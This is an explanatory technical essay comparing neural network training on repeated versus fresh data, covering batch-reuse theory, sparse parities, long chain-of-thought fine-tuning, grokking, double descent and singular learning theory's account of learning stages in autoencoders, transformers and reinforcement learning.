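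A second step on the same batch is different because the first step added a multiple of each input *x* to *w*, in proportion to its label. The squared length of *x* is about *d*, so this shifts the unit's value of *h* for that input by a noticeable amount, *cy*. (The other inputs in the batch are nearly perpendicular to *x*, so they contribute only noise.) The slope *σ*′(*h* + *cy*) now depends on the label, and expanding it in powers of *c* shows that the movement gains terms with averages E[*y*²*z*], E[*y*³*z*] and so on. E[*y*²*z*] is zero because *y*²*z* is an odd function of *z*, but E[*y*³*z*] is 324, so the second step can move the weights towards the right direction.

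*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) describes "hidden progress" in the first step on a batch. After that step, the weights are no better aligned with the right direction, but they hold information about each label along the corresponding input. In simulations with 5,000 dimensions and batches of 15,000 samples, two steps on one batch produced clear alignment, while steps on new batches produced none. Neither method worked within a few steps when the label was *z*⁴ − 6*z*² + 3. That label is the same for *z* and −*z*, so no power of it indicates which way to move the weights.

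Reusing samples can greatly reduce the number needed. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) analyses training that uses one sample at a time and takes two steps on each. Ignoring constant factors, this method finds the direction for *y* = *z*³ − 3*z* after about *d* samples, whereas one-pass SGD needs about *d*². With 1,000 dimensions, that is a thousand samples instead of a million. For the fourth-power target, reuse takes slightly more than *d* samples and one-pass SGD about *d*³. The proof covers only immediate repetition, but Arnaboldi and colleagues expect ordinary epochs to have the same effect, because the samples in between should barely disturb the information stored along each input.

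The benefit also depends on the learning rate, which determines the size of *c*. Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2025), in *From Information to Generative Exponent*, derived the number of samples needed for any learning rate *η* in the first of the two steps. The information exponent in their title is the lowest degree at which the label correlates with *z*, and the generative exponent is the lowest degree after the best possible transformation of the label. For *z*³ − 3*z* they are 3 and 1. Under suitable conditions on the activation function, their formula for this target is roughly the smaller of

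*d*² and *d*/(*ηd*)²

In 10,000 dimensions, training with a learning rate of 1/10,000 needs about 10,000 samples. At 1/100,000, it needs about a million. At 1/1,000,000 or below, it needs about 100 million, the same as training that never repeats a sample.

The effect of reuse is less clear when training takes infinitely small steps on a fixed dataset. Dandi and colleagues expect reuse to help here too, since the labels should still leave a trace along each input. Tsiolis and colleagues note that the best known guarantees for this kind of training still depend on the information exponent, so those guarantees don't establish a benefit from reuse.

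Reuse can also change the timing of learning stages. Arnaboldi and colleagues trained networks on a target with two relevant directions, *z*₁ + (*z*₂³ − 3*z*₂), using either one-pass SGD or repeated samples. Both methods learned the first direction after about *d* steps. The network that reused samples learned the second after about *d* steps as well, but one-pass SGD needed about *d*². A fresh-data run would therefore have a long plateau after learning the first direction, while a run with repeated samples would have almost none. This challenges the developmental hypothesis more directly than a difference in final error, because the hypothesis concerns how learning unfolds.

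### Sparse parities

The theory of batch reuse doesn't explain every case where repetition helps. In a sparse parity problem, each input is a list of values that are either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of a few of them, which the network must identify. Changing any relevant value reverses the label, so knowing only some of them doesn't help predict it. Arnaboldi and colleagues found that a closely related target, the sign of *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃, stays hard even when training repeats each sample.

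In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that networks can learn faster from a smaller dataset. In one experiment, each input had 20 binary values, six of which determined the label. The researchers trained one set of networks on all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs at every step, which gives the exact gradient of the population loss, and another set on a fixed random subset of 16,384. The networks trained on the subset learned the task in about 1,500 steps, while those trained on the full population needed more than 2,000. Each step on the subset also took much less computation, so the total computation fell by a factor of about a hundred.

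This is an unusually clean comparison because neither run has noise from choosing batches. Both runs also use each of their samples the same number of times, once per step, so the number of repeats can't be the cause.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the layers grow relative to each other. In a two-layer network, the first layer must find the relevant values, but its gradient is proportional to the second-layer weights, which start small. Over the full population, positive and negative labels nearly cancel, so the second layer gets only a weak push to grow. A random subset has chance imbalances. With 16,384 samples, an average that would be zero over the full population is typically off by about 1/√16,384, or 1/128. Because the run reuses the same samples, these imbalances keep pushing the second-layer weights in the same direction at every step. With fresh data, the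 imbalances differ from batch to batch and mostly cancel.

They tested this explanation by training networks first on a small set with random labels, and then on the large set with the correct ones. The random labels contain no information about the task, yet these networks learned the task about as quickly as networks that started on a small set with correct labels. Choosing suitable starting weights for each layer, or giving the first layer a higher learning rate than the second, could remove the small set's advantage entirely.

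Fresh data did worse on sparse parities because of how the experimenters had set up the network, and a better setup made the two runs match. Small datasets also helped less in wider networks and more in deeper ones and on harder tasks. Liu and colleagues expect no speedup for linear regression and don't expect to see one in most web text, which agrees with the theorems and language-model experiments described earlier.

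A related effect may occur when a transformer learns to attend to only a few positions in its input. According to slides by Lampinen, D'Angelo and colleagues on *The emergence of sparse attention*, this skill appears more slowly when the training data is more varied, and repetition can speed it up.

### Repetition in reasoning fine-tuning

The most practical evidence for repetition comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a language model already trained on a large body of text. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked solutions written by other language models. Every run in the table took 51,200 steps, with one example per step. The accuracies are averages over two years of a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

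| Epochs | Distinct examples | Accuracy, Olmo3-7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 29.1% | 92.2% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 22.9% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 12.4% | 100% |

Olmo3-7B did more than twice as well after 128 epochs on 400 examples as after one epoch on 51,200. Qwen3-4B did best at eight epochs and lost most of its gain at higher epoch counts. The researchers had chosen each model's learning rate to suit the single-epoch run, so the comparison if anything favoured fresh data.

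Much of the gain seems to come from learning to finish an answer. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. An unfinished answer scores nothing, so one-epoch models couldn't have averaged much above 24% however well they reasoned. Whether the example solutions were correct mattered little. Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on the 2024 competition after 16 epochs on solutions with wrong final answers, compared with 37.3% after the same training on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that the failed solutions may come from harder problems, but they leave the cause of the overall benefit open.

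This result is compatible with both the 2020 claim and the harm from repetition in pretraining, because it comes from a different test. The loss on held-out solutions, the closest equivalent to the earlier studies' test loss, kept rising as the models memorised their training examples, but the models got better at writing their own long answers to exam questions.

### Grokking

In all these cases, the difference between reused and fresh data can appear while the network is still fitting its training set. In grokking, by contrast, test accuracy rises long after training accuracy is perfect. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 in small transformers trained on modular arithmetic. For division modulo 97, they trained a network on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. The network fitted the training half in under a thousand steps but took close to a million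 to do equally well on the other half.

A similarly sudden change appears in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025). Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, a transformer's accuracy rose to 100% for all four moduli in its range that are multiples of 23.

The 2020 comparison would stop at saturation, near step 1,000 of Power and colleagues' run, so it would not cover the later rise in accuracy. But the two runs may already differ by saturation. A fresh-data run would draw from all 9,312 problems and soon see every one, including those used for testing. It could answer the test problems by memorising the table, which a network that has seen only half of the table can't do. A large gap before saturation would be an exception to the match, but on a tiny artificial task unlike the image datasets that Nakkiran and colleagues had in mind.

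Grokking, in the strict sense, is a long delay between fitting the training set and doing well on new problems. A fresh-data run can't show this delay if there are too many problems to memorise, because its training error is also its test error. Sudden learning, however, doesn't require reused data. In 2022, Boaz Barak and colleagues trained networks on fresh samples of sparse parity problems and observed that they could stay near chance for a long time and then improve abruptly.

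Fitting the training set first can also prevent learning. Charton and Kempe trained ten models to find the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, using 200,000 distinct matrices each. In all ten, the test loss levelled off after about ten epochs. In six of them, it then began to rise, and accuracy stayed at about 2%. In the other four, it dropped again and accuracy rose above 95% before the models started to overfit. The models differed only in their random seeds, so sample size and the number of steps were not enough to predict whether a model would learn the task.

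### Epoch-wise double descent

Test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run, a pattern called epoch-wise double descent. Nakkiran and colleagues found it in image classifiers in 2019, most clearly when some of the training labels were wrong. The network first learns patterns that hold for most images, which lowers its test error. It then begins to fit the wrong labels, and test error rises, peaking at about the point where the network can only just fit its training set. With further training, the network fits the wrong labels in a way that does less harm to its predictions on other images, and test error falls again.

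A fresh-data run should not show such a peak, because it never trains on the same mislabeled example twice. The bootstrap error would therefore grow as the fixed-data run approaches the peak and shrink afterwards.

Much of this happens before saturation, unlike the late improvement in grokking, so the stopping rule doesn't exclude it. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledged this exception to the match in 2020. Their use of soft error may hide part of the effect, because memorising noisy labels raises hard error more than soft error.

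## Stages of learning in the Bayesian posterior and in gradient training

The comparisons so far cover only forms of gradient training, but the developmental hypothesis also concerns the Bayesian posterior. Singular learning theory gives a formula for how the posterior's probability moves between regions of weight settings as the sample grows, and researchers have used this formula to look for matching stages in training runs.

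### The free energy of a region

The posterior probability of a region of weight settings around a solution is proportional to a sum over the settings in that region. Each setting contributes its prior probability times the probability it gives to the *n* samples. The free energy *F* is minus the logarithm of this sum, so a region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior. If the free energies of two regions differ by 3, the region with the lower free energy is e³, or about 20, times as probable as the other.

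For large *n*, Watanabe's formula gives the free energy of a region as approximately

*F*(*n*) ≈ *nL* + *λ* log *n* + *c*

Here *L* is the loss of the best solution in the region, measured as the average negative log probability of a sample. The learning coefficient *λ* measures the complexity of that solution, and *c* is treated as a constant.

The term *nL* grows with every sample, because each one multiplies the region's probability by about e^(−*L*). The term *λ* log *n* comes from how many nearby settings are almost as good as the best one. A setting whose loss is higher by *ε* is e^(−*nε*) times as probable as the best one, so only settings within about 1/*n* of the best loss contribute much. The volume of settings within *ε* of the best loss shrinks roughly as *ε*^*λ* for small *ε*. The volume that contributes is therefore about *n*^(−*λ*), and its negative logarithm is *λ* log *n*.

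A simple solution can have a higher loss and still hold most of the posterior when *n* is small. Going from 500 samples to 1,000 doubles the cost of a high loss, but it adds only 0.69*λ* to the cost of complexity. If region B has a lower loss and a higher coefficient than region A, the posterior favours A at first and B later. The critical sample size is where the two free energies are equal:

*n* (*L*_A − *L*_B) = (*λ*_B − *λ*_A) log *n* + (*c*_B − *c*_A)

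A region's posterior probability depends exponentially on its free energy, so the posterior can shift from one region to another over a fairly narrow range of sample sizes.

### What the learning coefficient counts

In the simplest case, the loss rises quadratically in some directions around a solution and stays flat in the others. Each quadratic direction adds ½ to the coefficient, and flat directions add nothing. A direction in which the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance adds ¼, because more settings along it have almost the same loss as the solution.

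In a regular statistical model, every direction in parameter space changes the predictions, so the learning coefficient is half the number of parameters everywhere. All solutions are equally complex, so loss and complexity don't trade off. Neural networks can have solutions that leave some weights unused, and those solutions have lower learning coefficients.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on an autoencoder small enough that they could work out several solutions exactly. The network compresses six input features into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original six. Only one feature is active at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced this kind of network in 2022 to study how a model can represent more features than it has dimensions.

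The network assigns each feature an arrow in the plane. An active feature produces a point along its own arrow, and the network computes each output from how far that point lies along the corresponding arrow. It then adds an adjustable constant, called a bias, and replaces negative results with zero. Two arrows at right angles don't interfere, so the network can represent four features without error by arranging their arrows in a square and leaving out the other two features.

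When five arrows form a regular pentagon (the 5-gon), the network represents one more feature, but neighbouring arrows are only 72 degrees apart, so an active feature produces a small false signal in its neighbours. Negative biases partly remove this signal. The 5-gon has a loss of 0.06874, of which about 0.056 comes from ignoring the sixth feature. The hexagon (the 6-gon) represents all six features with more interference, but its loss is lower, at 0.04819.

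The network has 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so the 6-gon has 17 directions that affect the loss and a coefficient of 8.5. In the 5-gon, the three parameters that make up the ignored feature's arrow and bias can also vary, within limits, without affecting the loss, so 14 directions remain and the coefficient is 7.

To estimate the difference in the constants, Chen and colleagues used the prior, a standard normal distribution that makes large weights less probable. The 6-gon needs longer arrows and larger biases, so its constant is higher by about 2.75. The critical sample size then solves

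0.02055 *n* = 1.5 log *n* + 2.7535

which gives *n* = 601. The table shows what the same figures imply at other sample sizes.

| Samples | Free energy of the 5-gon | Free energy of the 6-gon | Predicted odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.5 | 61.1 | about 730 to 1 for the 5-gon |
| 400 | 73.1 | 76.6 | about 34 to 1 for the 5-gon |
| 600 | 89.6 | 89.7 | about even |
| 800 | 105.4 | 101.7 | about 39 to 1 for the 6-gon |
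| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | about 1,700 to 1 for the 6-gon |

### How well the prediction fits

The formula is exact only as *n* grows without limit, so Chen and colleagues also sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method moves through the weight settings and, if it works well, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For each sample size, they generated ten datasets and ran six chains on each, then counted the corners and positive biases in every sampled solution. The most common solution changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between sample sizes of 600 and 700.

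The agreement is less exact than it looks. In the probability model that Chen and colleagues define, the negative log probability of a sample is half its squared error, plus a constant, but their calculation uses the full squared error as the loss. Halving the losses, as the model implies, changes the prediction considerably.

| Loss used in the formula | Critical size with the prior's constants | Critical size without them |
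|---|---|---|
| Full squared error | 601 | 445 |
| Half the squared error | 1,317 | about 1,010 |

The paper describes sampling from the model with the factor of one half, so the matching prediction would be about 1,317, roughly twice the observed value. The code may have left out this factor, in which case 601 is the right comparison. The constants could also be wrong. With the halved loss, a transition at 650 samples would need a difference in constants of about −3 instead of 2.75. An error of that size is possible because the estimate includes only the prior's density at each solution, and omits how steeply the loss rises around the solution and how much the unused weights can vary. Chen and colleagues describe the constant terms as poorly understood.

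The experiment therefore supports the direction and rough scale of the shift better than it supports the number 601. The sampled solutions moved from the simpler, less accurate polygon to the more complex, more accurate one as the dataset grew, and this finding doesn't depend on the factor of two.

Below 400 samples, the posterior is so spread out that many sampled solutions are hard to classify. In a test with 4,000 samples, the sampling chains mostly stayed near the solutions where they started, so the counts reflected the starting points more than the posterior.

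### Estimating the coefficient during training

Counting directions works for a few polygons, but a researcher following a training run needs a way to estimate the coefficient at any point. The usual method, developed by Edmund Lau and colleagues, explores the weight settings near the current one, *w*\*, and measures how much the loss rises on average:

estimated *λ* = *nβ* × (average loss near *w*\* − loss at *w*\*)

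The program explores by taking gradient steps with added random noise, while another term pulls the weights back towards *w*\*. The factor *β*, commonly set to 1/log *n*, reduces the influence of the data so that the weights can move further. If many directions are flat, the noise mostly moves the weights without raising the loss, so the estimate is low. When the loss is quadratic in *d* directions and flat in the rest, the average rise in loss is about *d*/(2*nβ*), which gives the correct estimate of *d*/2.

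The coefficient is strictly defined only at a local minimum of the population loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. The estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. In the polygon experiments, Chen and colleagues got negative estimates for some solutions with many flat directions. The true coefficient can't be negative, but the estimates still ranked the solutions correctly. Changes in the estimate during training are therefore more informative than any single value.

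### Gradient training on the same autoencoder

Chen and colleagues also trained the autoencoder with SGD on a fixed dataset of 1,000 samples. With batches of 20, an epoch took 50 steps, so a run of 4,500 epochs took 225,000 steps and used each sample 4,500 times.

Each run started with the network close to a 4-gon so that it would pass through several high-loss solutions. In runs with transitions, the loss stayed nearly constant and then fell abruptly to a new plateau, and the estimated coefficient rose at each fall. In one run, the network moved from one variant of the 4-gon to another, then to the 5-gon. Fewer than a third of the 30 random seeds produced any transition.

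In a further experiment, 400 runs started from solutions drawn from the posterior at 100 samples and again trained on 1,000. These runs also settled at loss values that matched known polygons, and the polygons with lower loss had higher estimated coefficients.

The same set of solutions therefore describes both the plateaus in training and the regions where the posterior concentrates. This is partly expected, because both processes depend on the shape of the loss, and gradient descent slows down wherever the gradient is close to zero, as it is at each polygon.

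But the two processes ended in different places. With 1,000 samples, most of the posterior is at the 6-gon, and repeating those samples doesn't change the posterior. Training on 1,000 samples for thousands of epochs took some networks to the 5-gon, but Chen and colleagues never saw one go from there to the 6-gon. They suggest this transition may be possible but very unlikely at any given step.

The timing also doesn't match if each sample used in training counts as one more sample for the posterior. For the transition from a 4-gon with one positive bias to the 5-gon, the formula gives a critical sample size of about 380. Training had used 380 different samples by step 19, well within the first epoch. The researchers measured the coefficient only once every 1,500 steps, so the plateaus visible in those measurements must have lasted far longer than 19 steps. If training time stands in for sample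 size here, the conversion must depend on something besides the number of samples used, such as the learning rate.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Based on these results, Chen and colleagues proposed that the transitions in neural network training have "Bayesian antecedents". If training moves a network from region A to region B, then at some sample size the posterior should also begin to favour B over A. They didn't propose the reverse, so the missing transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon doesn't contradict their hypothesis.

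Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of transition need not be related, but the free energy formula makes the hypothesis testable. A transition in training lowers the loss. If it also raises the coefficient, the formula usually gives a critical sample size. If it lowers both, the new region has lower free energy at every sample size, ignoring the constants, so the posterior never switches from the old region to the new one. All the transitions the team observed in the autoencoder raised the estimated coefficient. In two cases, though, the critical size was so small that the answer depended heavily on the constants, and the analysis was inconclusive.

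The order of the transitions provides another test. Ignoring the constants, a transition happens at a larger sample size if it reduces the loss by less per unit of added complexity. If training passes through the regions in the order of their critical sizes, each transition should bring a smaller reduction per unit than the one before. The move from the 4-gon with one positive bias to the 5-gon reduced the loss by about 0.018 per unit. Some networks then moved to a variant of the 5-gon, which reduced it by only 0.005 per unit. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the other sequences they observed.

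That variant of the 5-gon illustrates how weak the hypothesis is. The ordinary 5-gon always outputs zero for the feature it ignores, while the variant always outputs 1/12, the feature's average value. This lowers the loss from 0.06874 to 0.06180, but it fixes the values of three more parameters, so the coefficient rises from 7 to 8.5. The variant is as complex as the 6-gon but less accurate.

With the full squared error, the formula gives a critical size of about 1,590 samples for the change from the 5-gon to its variant. By then, the 6-gon is more than 100 million times as probable as either of them. The two regions change order in the posterior, which is enough for the hypothesis to hold, but almost none of the probability is in either region when this happens. Chen and colleagues call this a local transition, as opposed to a global one, which changes the region that holds the most probability.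 The developmental hypothesis requires global transitions, because it is the claim that training goes through the same stages as the posterior.

In the same example, the networks made this change while training on only 1,000 samples, although the posterior would need about 1,590. Extra training time on reused data may have substituted for extra samples. However, gradient descent follows the slope of the loss and has no explicit penalty for complexity, so it could have made the change for reasons unrelated to the posterior.

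### Stages in transformers

Nobody has a catalogue of solutions for a language model, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, used the estimated coefficient itself to find the stages. They trained a language model with about 3 million weights on text from the Pile, a large public collection, and a transformer with about 50,000 weights on in-context linear regression. In this task, each input contains several examples of a linear relationship and one further point, and the model has to infer the relationship to predict the value at that point.

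They estimated the coefficient at many points in each run, smoothed the resulting curve, and set the boundaries between stages where it was briefly level. A stage here is a period of change between two plateaus, whereas in the autoencoder the plateaus themselves were the stages.

The method found five stages in each model. Hoogland and colleagues then checked whether anything else had changed in the same periods.

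| Model and stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in estimated coefficient | What the model learned or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicting a token from the one before it |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Using position and common phrases |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attending to the previous token |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Continuing patterns seen earlier in the text |
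| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No major change found |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predicting zero whatever the examples |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | Using the examples |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Becoming less reliable on unusually large inputs |
| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | Further decline on large inputs; more weights near zero |
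| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No major change found |

The checks used separate measurements of the models' behaviour and structure. At the end of its first stage, for instance, the language model's predictions were closest to the frequencies with which one token follows another in the training text. During the second stage, removing information about token positions began to raise the loss, so the model must have started using that information.

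In the third and fourth stages, the model formed an induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the circuit raises the probability of "Lovelace". One part attends to the previous token, and another uses that information to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Parts of this circuit began to connect during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's attention patterns or predictions. A boundary in the coefficient therefore doesn't mark when a structure begins to form.

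Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages in training runs with other random seeds. In the regression model, standard measures of the curvature of the loss didn't show such clear boundaries. There is good evidence that the coefficient detects real changes in these two models, but the researchers had to choose which behaviours to check. They also didn't establish a causal link in either direction between changes in the coefficient and changes in the models.

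The connection with Bayesian stages is weaker. In the third language stage and the third and fourth regression stages, both the loss and the estimated coefficient fell. According to the free energy formula, the later solution would then be more probable at every sample size, so the posterior would not favour the earlier one first. The constants might change this, or the estimates might be unreliable so far from a minimum. Hoogland and colleagues note that simplification also occurs in grokking and regard a full theoretical explanation as an open problem.

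In the regression model, many weights in the final normalisation layer (which rescales the signals before the output) went to zero during the third and fourth stages. The output then depended on only a few of the model's internal dimensions, so many other weights stopped affecting it. This plausibly lowered the coefficient while predictions on typical inputs kept improving slightly.

The order test gives a mixed result for the language model. Its loss fell by 0.088 per unit of added complexity in the first stage, 0.054 in the second and 0.046 in the fourth, which is the order the formula requires. But in the fifth stage it fell by 0.19 per unit. The third stage has no such figure because the coefficient fell. These figures are rough because they come from estimates with their own errors, but they give little support to the idea that all five stages follow the order of a Bayesian sequence.

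Hoogland and colleagues date every stage by training step. If a model sees each sample only once, it has also seen a fixed number of different samples by step 900, when the first language stage ends. On repeated data, the stages could come at the same steps or only after the model has seen the same number of different samples. Finding out which would require training a second model on a smaller, repeated dataset and looking for the stages again.

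### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers, so the usual posterior has no likelihood to work with. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the agent's. Its generalised posterior makes a setting of the weights less probable as the estimated regret rises. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, the free energy of a region again has the form

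*F*(*n*) ≈ *n* × regret + *λ* log *n*

where *n* is the number of attempts at the task. The conditions hold at the best solutions if, for example, the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal strategy. For solutions that are only locally best, the theorem needs a further assumption. This matters because the early stages of learning are usually at such solutions.

They tested the theory on a mouse looking for cheese in a grid with 11 × 11 free squares. The reward is larger if the mouse reaches the cheese sooner. In some attempts the cheese is always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. Heading for the corner is therefore a simple strategy that often works, while going straight to the cheese requires the mouse to take account of where the cheese is.

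In one typical run, the agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then moved more predictably towards the top-left, passing through the cheese when it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated coefficient rose, as the theory predicted. There are only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

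The last stage was again an exception to the simple pattern. In every run, the estimated coefficient gradually fell during this stage, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed. The network apparently came to represent the same strategy more simply. This fits the formula more easily than the transformer results do, since at equal regret a lower coefficient means a lower free energy. However, the change still occurs within a stage and has no critical sample size.

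This experiment is a form of fresh-data run, because the agent learns from new attempts in each batch. After *S* steps with batches of *B* attempts, it has used *BS* attempts. The researchers set *n* equal to this number when they compare training with the generalised posterior, so both use the same amount of data. However, the data changes as the agent improves, because a better agent makes different attempts. SGD also uses each attempt only once, while the posterior at each sample size *n* takes all *n* attempts into account.

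### Varying time and sample size separately

These studies mostly follow learning as either sample size or training time changes, not both. Chen and colleagues changed the sample size when they sampled the posterior, but all their training runs used datasets of 1,000 samples. Hoogland and colleagues followed their models through training time. In the mouse experiment, time and the number of attempts increase together, so we can't tell from the results which of them determines when a stage occurs.

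To separate the two, researchers would need to train the same network on datasets of several sizes, record its stage of learning throughout each run, and compare the results with the posterior at each size. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem covers changes in both training time and sample size for kernel methods, but it doesn't include a posterior.

The polygon autoencoder would be a good model for trying this, since its main solutions are known and its posterior can be sampled at dataset sizes on both sides of the transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon. If training follows the posterior for its own dataset, networks trained on 300 samples should stop at simpler polygons than networks trained on 1,000, however long they train. If repeated samples can substitute for new ones, the smaller dataset should at most delay the later polygons. A fresh-data run with the same starting weights would show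 which transitions SGD fails to make even with unlimited samples.

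## Whether equal test error means the same stages of learning

An argument from the deep bootstrap finding to the developmental hypothesis needs three premises:

1. Until saturation, *t* steps on fixed data give about the same test error as *t* steps on fresh data.
2. The match covers what the two networks compute and how they compute it, as well as how often they are wrong.
3. A network that has made one pass over *m* fresh samples resembles a Bayesian posterior on *m* samples.

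This argument is reconstructed by combining two lines of research and doesn't come from a particular author. If all three premises held, then at any step before saturation, a fixed-data run would resemble a posterior on as many samples as the run had processed, counting repeats. The run would also go through its stages in the same order as the posterior.

The hypothesis usually takes a weaker form. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) suppose that the solutions SGD favors at step *t* are like those the posterior favors at some sample size that grows with *t*. They don't specify the sample size, so their version requires only that the stages come in the same order.

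The first premise is well supported for image classifiers scored by soft error, but the match ends earlier in language models and fails on some arithmetic tasks. Even where the match holds, the other two premises need separate evidence.

### Equal errors and different answers

Suppose two classifiers each get 200 out of 1,000 test images wrong. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every image. If they never get the same image wrong, they disagree on 400 images, or 40% of the test set. Two networks can disagree on an image only if at least one of them is wrong, so the largest possible disagreement is the sum of their error rates.

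This limit is useful late in training, when errors are rare. Two networks with 5% error each must agree on at least 90% of images. Early in training, when both might be wrong half the time, they could disagree on every image. Equal test error is therefore least informative when much of the learning happens.

Even two fresh-data runs would disagree somewhat, because different starting weights and batches lead to different mistakes. A fair test would compare how much a fixed-data network disagrees with its fresh-data partner to how much two fresh-data networks disagree with each other. Vyas and colleagues used a similar baseline for batch size. In Ghosh and colleagues' theorem for kernel methods, the fixed-data and fresh-data models converge to the same function for a time, but those models can't form new features.

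Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, developed a method that could help compare paired runs. They trained a family of transformers on related tasks and tested each one on the same 512 input sequences at many points in training. Each model makes 16 predictions per sequence, so a list of 8,192 numbers describes its behaviour at each point. They then found the few directions in which these lists varied most, across all models and training points, and plotted each training run as a path along those directions.

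Plotting a fixed-data run and a fresh-data run in this way would show whether they take the same path or only reach the same error at the same time. The plot would miss some differences, since the two main directions captured only 27.5% of the variation in Carroll and colleagues' experiment.

Maria Refinetti and colleagues in 2023, and Nora Belrose and colleagues in 2024, developed tests for the order in which networks learn features of the data. They found that networks first use simple statistics of their inputs, such as averages and correlations between pairs of pixels, and use more complex patterns later. Applying these tests to both runs in a pair would show whether reusing data changes the order or timing of these stages.

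### The same answers from different structures

Two networks that give the same answers on every test image may still compute them differently. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that this matters for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Networks that do equally well in testing can behave differently in new conditions, and ordinary tests don't reveal which will behave as intended.

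A network's internal structure can also change without a visible change in its error. In Dandi and colleagues' analysis of batch reuse, a network's first step on a batch stores information about the labels without improving its predictions. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, parts of the induction circuit began to connect before the model's predictions changed.

Stages are harder to see in large models. Murfet told Filan that a large model might be forming one structure while other parts of the model are still memorising the names of US presidents. The total loss would keep falling steadily even if that structure developed in distinct stages. Two runs could therefore have similar loss curves but form the structure at different times.

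Murfet's group tries to detect such local stages by freezing all the weights outside one part of the model, such as an attention head, and estimating the learning coefficient for that part alone. Comparing these estimates between fixed-data and fresh-data runs would test the premise about structure more directly than comparing test errors. The estimates for both networks should use the same new samples, because a network that has memorised its training set has an unusually low loss on that set.

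Researchers would also need to agree on what counts as a stage. Murfet describes a transition in training as a move from the influence of one critical point (where the gradient of the loss is zero) to that of another, but says he knows of no agreed formal definition. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same two runs went through matching stages.

### Skills that appear one at a time

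A model simple enough to solve exactly shows how training time and dataset size can affect the stages of learning in similar ways. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, studied a set of sparse parity problems, each treated as a separate skill. Part of the input indicates which skill to use. The rest is a string of bits, a few of which determine the answer. Some skills come up much more often than others, and the frequency of the *k*-th most common skill is proportional to *k*^(−(*α*+1)).

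In the solvable model, the functions for the skills are built in, and training only has to set the strength of each one. That strength is the product of two weights, like the product of two layers in a network. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so a skill that starts weak grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. If the correct strength is *S*, the strength of skill *k* after *T* steps is

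*R*ₖ(*T*) = *S* / (1 + (*S*/*R*ₖ(0) − 1) e^(−2*η p*ₖ*ST*))

where *η* is the learning rate and *p*ₖ is the share of the training samples that use the skill. On fresh data, *p*ₖ is the skill's true frequency. On a fixed dataset, it is the skill's share of that dataset. Setting *R*ₖ to half of *S* gives the number of steps that the skill takes to reach half strength:

*T*ₖ = ln(*S*/*R*ₖ(0) − 1) / (2*η p*ₖ*S*)

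A single sample of a skill is enough to learn it if training time is unlimited, but with no samples, *p*ₖ is zero and the skill's strength never changes. The average number of random samples needed to get the first example of a skill is one divided by the skill's frequency.

The table applies these formulas to five skills with *α* = 0.6, as in one of Nam and colleagues' experiments. The other values are illustrative, with *S* = 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting strength of 0.001 for every skill. The last two columns are for a fixed dataset of ten samples.

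| Skill | True frequency | Average samples until the first example | Steps to half strength, fresh data | Examples in the fixed dataset | Steps to half strength, fixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.3% | 1.7 | 58 | 6 | 58 |
| 2 | 19.6% | 5.1 | 177 | 2 | 173 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 9.8 | 338 | 1 | 345 |
| 4 | 6.4% | 15.5 | 535 | 1 | 345 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 22.2 | 765 | 0 | never |

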